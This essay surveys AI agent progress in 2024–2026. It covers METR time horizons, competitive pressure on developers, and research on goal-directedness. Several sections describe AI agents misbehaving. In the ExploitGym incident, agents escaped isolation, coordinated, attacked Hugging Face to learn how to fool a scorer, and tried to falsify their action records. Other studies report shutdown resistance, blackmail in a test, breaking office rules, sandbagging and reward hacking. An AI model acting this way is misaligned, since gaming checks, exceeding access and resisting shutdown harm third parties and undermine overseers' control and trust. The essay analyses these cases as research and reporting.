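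Better agents came from a change in training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In 2025 it released Operator, which uses a web browser; deep research, which searches the web and writes reports; and Codex, which writes software. Anthropic released its own programming agent, Claude Code. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train deep research on hard browsing tasks and Codex on real programming tasks. In a programming task, the model might receive faulty software, read the files, change the code and run the tests. If the tests pass, the reward strengthens all the steps that led there. MONA, the method Farquhar and colleagues tested, would instead have rewarded each step on its own.

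Training on tasks seems to have brought much of the progress of these years. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text before any further training. It measured this by *log-perplexity*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in the training that follows text prediction, and that prediction has improved again since GPT-5.3. The measurements may be misleading, because OpenAI tested on little text and changed the way it divides text into pieces. If they are roughly right, Barak's 2023 account, in which nearly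 all of a model's ability came from predicting text, soon stopped describing how the models improved.

The products also partly fit both sides of the disagreement between Drexler and Ngo. An agent such as Codex works on one assignment and stops, as Drexler's services do. But the same general model answers questions, writes software and searches the web, which fits Ngo's expectation that one system with broad abilities would be cheaper than many narrow ones.

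### Which of Shah's doubts held

In 2019, Shah had doubts about reinforcement learning, saying that its agents failed in unfamiliar situations and that long jobs gave them too few attempts to learn from.

Shah's doubt about unfamiliar situations fitted agents that learned a single game from scratch. Developers later started with a network already trained on an enormous amount of text, and a model trained further on some programming tasks could then do many others. Shah was right that plain reinforcement learning would not be enough on its own, but it contributed much more than his essay suggests.

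The shortage of attempts remains a limit. If a model needs half an hour for a programming task that software can check, a developer who runs 10,000 copies at once gets 10,000 attempts in that time. Nobody can get 10,000 attempts at running a company for a year that quickly, because the results depend on customers and rivals who respond at their own speed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, similarly reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

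Spending more on reinforcement learning didn't remove the limit at once. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would let models complete eight-hour software tasks with a 50 per cent success rate by August 2025. Developers did increase it, but progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump.

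### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of these agents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task typically takes people. This differs from the training horizon that MONA shortens. A model with a METR horizon of five hours may finish a five-hour task in minutes, and the METR horizon doesn't measure whether the model has goals that extend beyond the end of the task.

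To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. With t for the time people need and h for the horizon, the curve has the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put h for Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. The same model succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. These two points give β = 0.58, which implies success on about 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 30 per cent of twenty-hour tasks. A manager who can tolerate one failure in five would therefore hand over half-hour jobs, whatever the headline number.

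The 50 per cent readings have grown very quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | roughly 16 hours | Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* |

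METR changed its set of tasks in early 2026, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones, so the Opus 4.5 reading is not strictly comparable with the later two. After that change, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets and they could no longer increase it as fast.

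The longest time horizons are also the least certain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because few of its tasks were long enough to test such a model. METR warned of the same noise when it measured Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them thirty, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady exponential growth in time horizons can therefore hide large differences in how much each model improved.

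Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the tasks. Software can score all of them, which leaves little room for judgement. None involves working with or against anyone else, few require the model to conserve resources, and very few penalise mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that those people were too similar to its own staff. These objections make the measure weaker evidence about agents in ordinary jobs, but they do less to undermine the trend, since the same kinds of task were far beyond the models of 2022.

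METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

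In developers' records of their own work, agents complete shorter tasks than they do on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finished internal research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If these estimates are right, the task length at which agents succeeded half the time was two or three hours, several times shorter than the benchmark reading for Mythos Preview. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

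Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. He puts the task length at about nine minutes inside Google and sixteen inside OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. An estimate for current models based on benchmark scores is 33 times OpenAI's figure. Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length, because it times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. But even after a full tenfold adjustment, the benchmark estimate would still be about three times OpenAI's figure.

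In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

### Demand for agents

Better test results don't guarantee that companies will use agents. In May, the newsletter Faster, Please! suggested that even a record result on METR's tasks would not by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI, because they still weren't sure they trusted it.

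Demand for agents is clearer inside the laboratories. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. Staff at an AI company are unusual customers and don't pay the bill, but their answer suggests that agents are worth a lot to the people who compete to build the next ones.

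This is the most direct way competition favours agents. A developer who refused to build them would lose sales and do its own research more slowly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect on research speed. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

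Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary. So most of this gain came from people working with agents, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

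### Competitive pressure in the developers' own words

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest evidence that rivals affect a developer's willingness to stop. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

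A condition of this kind is reasonable for one firm but weak as a rule for an industry. At most one developer can have a significant lead at any time, so if every developer adopted the condition, all the others would carry on. If the two leaders were close together, nobody would pause. In the two-firm example, a firm following this condition would hold back only when its rival couldn't take any customers.

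Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of its report, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and agrees that the situation looks grim. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be a good reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could make a race more dangerous. But the removals leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion, and a regulator with only the public version could not act on it.

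In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) accepts that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit and "the race they believe themselves to be in". He writes that each American company thinks it must arrive before the others because only it will use the technology morally. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that belief would count as high enmity. Bengio rejects the belief and argues that leaders who say they have a choice don't act as if they do. Anthropic has since become the first AI laboratory to sell shares to the public (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*), which gives it more investors to answer to.

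### The pauses of 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and stopped running them internally with tools, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

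In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. By late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes it as highly intelligent but bad at working out what its user wants, and too good at pleasing automated graders.

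These decisions count against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice, because OpenAI gave up time and a product while its rivals carried on. But the sacrifice was small. If horizons still grew tenfold a year, a rival would gain about 7 per cent in 11 days. Two months without a new flagship would matter more, because a rival would gain nearly half. In both cases OpenAI slowed down, then went back to building the same kind of agent with better containment.

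People inside the industry also called for a wider slowdown. Infobae notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for one before METR published its assessment. Bengio wrote that he, Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches to the UN Security Council. Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. That is an extreme forecast, and Mowshowitz suspected that some people were overreacting to METR's report.

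OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures as a step towards such a slowdown. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Altman hoped developers could agree on common limits. So a company can accept a competitive disadvantage to make an agreement easier.

A cap on log-perplexity would be a poor limit on agents. Log-perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, and Mowshowitz estimates that it misses at least half of what makes a model capable. Two developers with equally good predictors could then use very different amounts of reinforcement learning, so a cap would restrict what the underlying model knows but leave each company free to make it a more effective agent. Companies also divide up and select text differently, which would make their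 scores hard to compare.

### Money for the other path

LawZero has found backers for a system that only predicts, though on a far smaller scale. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars (a little over 200 million US dollars) to it. According to BetaKit, the money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero says it needs to pursue its research at scale. Bengio wrote in October that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more.

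Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). LawZero's grant would cover about two and a half hours of that spending. Much of the investment serves ordinary cloud customers, so OpenAI's internal use of agents is a closer comparison. At $2,400 per researcher per day and 250 working days a year, $200 million would pay for a year of agent use by about 330 researchers.

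Developers have spent far more on agents than on Bengio's design, so customers haven't been able to choose between the two. That makes it hard to say whether a system that only predicts could have competed. LawZero is a non-profit partly to protect its work from market and government pressure. Its survival therefore shows that public money can sustain an alternative, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would pay for the result.

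LawZero was founded to replace AI agents, but part of its appeal depends on them. BetaKit describes its system mainly as a monitor and guardrail for other companies' agents, so the need for it grows as those companies sell more of them. The speed of the AI race has also changed LawZero's plans. Bengio told CBS News in November that it had moved to shorter-term goals because he now expected things to go wrong sooner. LawZero wants to show that another way of training won't "almost systematically lead to reward hacking", in which a system cheats to get its reward and hides it. Bengio compared present methods to rewarding drivers for arriving early and putting speed detectors along the road, which teaches them to slow down only near the detectors.

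## Whether today's AI agents are goal-directed in the 2018 sense

An agent is goal-directed in Shah's sense if a goal predicts what it does in new situations, so working for hours without supervision isn't enough. The misspecified goal argument also assumes that the goal is long-term and gives the system reasons to avoid shutdown or gain resources. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models for these traits, and the behavior of a group of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is relevant to all of them.

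### Ability and willingness

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two. It defines goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal someone gives it.

The researchers tested models in a simulated world of building blocks. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading is typically off by 10 per cent. For a 10-centimetre block, averaging 25 readings cuts the typical error from 1 centimetre to 0.2.

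To find out how well a model could do, Everitt and colleagues first gave it the measuring job by itself. They then simulated a builder that measures with the same errors and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high, so a random pair has an average combined height of 16. If the model measures well enough to average 17.8 but averages only 17.2, it scores (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16) = 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

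In harder tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and then to build them while the simulation replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted with passages from Wikipedia. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks.

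Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, mainly because they gathered too little information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, and one reading was 11.3 centimetres, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only partly.

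The models' ranking by this score stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score captures a fairly stable trait. The ranking also differed from their ranking by skill. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that separating ability from willingness could help with awkward cases, such as a stone that can't move and so behaves the same whether or not its goal is to reach the cheese.

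However, the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and that aim would compete with careful measuring. Arghal and colleagues mention research on models that underperform in tests, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. This method would record such a model as lacking goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues couldn't test reasoning models properly, because those models often made up the simulation's replies. Most of today's agents are reasoning models, so the results are weak evidence about them.

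### Errors with and without a pattern

If a goal predicts a system's behaviour, it should also predict its mistakes. A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kilograms too high has a bias² of 4 and no variance. One that reads 2 kilograms too high half the time and 2 too low the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues call variance as a share of total error *error-incoherence*, so the first scale scores 0 and the second scores 1.

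Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science and general knowledge questions, real software faults to repair, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

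Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

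This conclusion needs two qualifications. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise because the model has improved. A scale that is correct half the time and 2 kilograms too high the other half has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 1. Recalibrating it removes the bias and halves the error, but raises its incoherence from 0.5 to 1. Inconsistent results are also compatible with a steady goal, since a burglar intent on getting into one house may try a different window every night.

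The tasks also all had a correct answer that matched what the researchers wanted, so models had little chance to learn a wrong goal from them. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to make up most of the remaining error as models improve, because only the other errors would shrink.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

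In *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026), The Straits Times reported two tests in which models seemed to protect themselves. Palisade Research found in July 2025 that OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown even when instructed to allow it. In March 2026, researchers at two Californian universities found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cooperated to avoid shutdown.

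Such results are hard to interpret. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, point to a follow-up analysis that attributes much of the shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or play the part that a dramatic story seems to call for. They therefore built seven ordinary office tasks. In one, an agent has to save the results of a training run before a cost-control system stops the run. It can export the results and request an extension, or break the rules by disabling the control. In another, it can cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without permission.

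Ten models attempted all eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took a shortcut of this kind in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. They took such shortcuts in 17 per cent of their runs, compared with 2 per cent for the other eight models.

Blocking the legitimate route made the biggest difference, raising the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. Shah's picture of search predicts that a system will take another route when the first one closes. But even if all 86 cases had come from the blocked version, the models would have kept to the rules in most of those runs. The tasks were also short, so they can't show whether any model had a goal that lasted beyond them.

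Two philosophical papers help explain why the rate could be so low. Omohundro's argument shows that power and survival are useful for most goals, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the inference that agents will therefore pursue them. For example, owning a lorry would help almost anyone who moves house, but most people rent one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that whether an agent pursues power and survival depends on what else it values and how much. A model that gives enough weight to following its instructions can know that disabling a control would help and still leave it alone.

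### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

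*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale.

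The trouble usually began when an agent got a task it couldn't complete in the intended way, which the benchmark's creators estimate is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce answers that would pass. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they inferred that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face in search of clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer rather than stealing the answers.

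As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

### What the agents were pursuing

If the agents had a long-term goal, access to another company's systems would have been valuable to them whatever happened in the test. The records contain little sign that the agents valued it this way. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in the attack once other agents found no link between Hugging Face and their tasks. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because people rely on the same records. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

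A goal that ends with the task explains much more of the agents' behavior. They pursued a passing score, trying one route after another and dropping those that failed. They also sought access, shared tools and helpers, because these would help them pass. So instrumental subgoals can appear without a long-term goal if a bounded task leaves enough time and means to pursue them.

Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. One agent worked out that its task was impossible, then passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Shah's planner and executor have the same weakness.

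But the goal of getting one's own task to pass does not explain all of the agents' behavior. Some agents deliberately ended or wrecked their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. An agent that sought only its own score would have left this to others. Many of those that volunteered had little budget left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they gave up little, but they still gained nothing by doing it. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers", and report a researcher's remark that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

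The remaining possibility is that the agents had no stable goal and were only behaving erratically. Parts of the episode fit this explanation, since cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict and one agent refused to join because it judged the work malicious. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. This consistency is weaker evidence of a stable goal than it would be if the agents had decided independently, because they read the same messages and influenced one another. Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, compared separate attempts.

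The agents seem best described as having a goal limited to the task, but widened from "my score" to "our scores". That goal predicts fairly well what they did in a situation nobody had planned, so they were goal-directed by Shah's 2018 test. It fell well short of the long-term goals in the misspecified goal argument, but it still led them to attack a company that had nothing to do with their test.

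### Goals that nobody specified

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) traces such incidents to the two stages of training. In the first, a model imitates human writing and, as LawZero also argues, picks up the writers' goals. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in that writing.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, after which the system keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Some of the resulting goals are vague, because human raters approve or disapprove without spelling out what they want. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary, notes that Bengio connects this to Goodhart's law. Rewards only imperfectly represent what developers want, and a more capable system is better at finding where the two differ.

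Bengio says words such as "seek" are shorthand, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument does not require consciousness. To predict how more capable agents will behave, he recommends asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. This is Shah's test, which Bengio applies with more confidence than Shah did in 2018. He expects larger models trained for longer to search better for ways to achieve their goals, which he says could make misbehaviour more severe.

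Bengio's account fits the search for a passing score well, but it fits the agents that volunteered to give up their own runs less well. He argues that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to cooperate, which explains sharing information better than it explains giving up a run. Imitation of human loyalty, or training in teamwork, may explain the volunteers better than reward-seeking does.

Bengio returns to the incident in an October newspaper article, *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة* (roughly, "Refusing blind surrender to autonomous AI systems"), and describes a conflict between the agents' task and the safety rules they had learned. He writes that none of the 1,200 agents alerted a human engineer, although they knew that what was happening broke those rules.

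Hägele and colleagues disagree with him about what to expect from more capable systems. They argue that a language model is not an optimiser to begin with, and that training it to act as one takes considerable effort and may be no easier than training it to have other properties. Random errors also accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. The two views are partly compatible, because a system may pursue an unintended goal unreliably. They differ on whether the unintended goals or the unreliability will diminish first.

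Others attribute the behaviour to imitation. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a preprint, argues that when models try to avoid shutdown, they are most likely reproducing a pattern from human writing, not deriving self-preservation from their goals. It cites a test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs when it had no ethical way to prevent its shutdown. The scenario involved an engineer's affair and resembled the plot of a thriller. The 5.1 per cent in the office tasks is much lower, as one would expect if dramatic scenarios encourage such behaviour, but the models and temptations also differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. The preprint doesn't test its explanation, and Bengio also counts imitation among the causes. The Hugging Face agents were not in a story, and they attacked a real company while taking a test.

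Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to describing such agents as reckless. In a reply to Bengio quoted in the Indian Express article *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she argues that an artefact has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests that its developers chose. She sees deceptive behaviour as evidence that the developer's precautions failed. She worries that talk of what a model wants makes a business decision look like an unavoidable technical problem.

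That is a fair warning about responsibility, and Bengio says he does not mean to absolve developers. But it does not settle whether attributing a goal to the system helps predict what it will do. A developer's incentives can produce a goal that the developer never wrote down, just as the call centre's bonus led staff to hang up on difficult callers.

### Alternatives built by the same training

These explanations have different consequences for a developer who starts from the usual training and wants to build a system without goals of its own.

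If the behaviour is mostly a learned performance, it depends on context. A system that only answers questions might do so impartially for months, then protect itself when a conversation resembles a story about a threatened machine. *Existential Indifference* suggests that selective further training, of the kind developers already use, could change the pattern. Testing would have to cover many kinds of situation and give dramatic ones as much weight as ordinary ones.

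If failures are mostly inconsistent, tools have an advantage over agents. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. A system that only gives advice can answer 32 times before anyone acts on it. An agent usually can't do this, because it can't undo an email or a payment and try again. But customers want reliable systems, so developers have a strong reason to train the inconsistency away. The remaining errors would be the consistent ones that the rewards had produced.

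Everitt and colleagues hope that measuring goal-directedness will let developers choose how goal-directed a system is. They acknowledge that developers could also use the measure to train systems to be more goal-directed, and the commercial reasons for doing so are strong.

Bengio's explanation is the most troubling for these alternatives because it says an AI's goals come from its training, not from the job it is given. Taking away a chatbot's tools does not remove what it learned from human approval, and a service that stops after an hour may still have learned to satisfy the checker instead of the client. LawZero therefore wants to change how its predictor learns as well as what it is allowed to do.

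The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far too many records to read, so they used AI to search and summarise them, which is the sort of bounded service Drexler had in mind. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two whose agents had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have.
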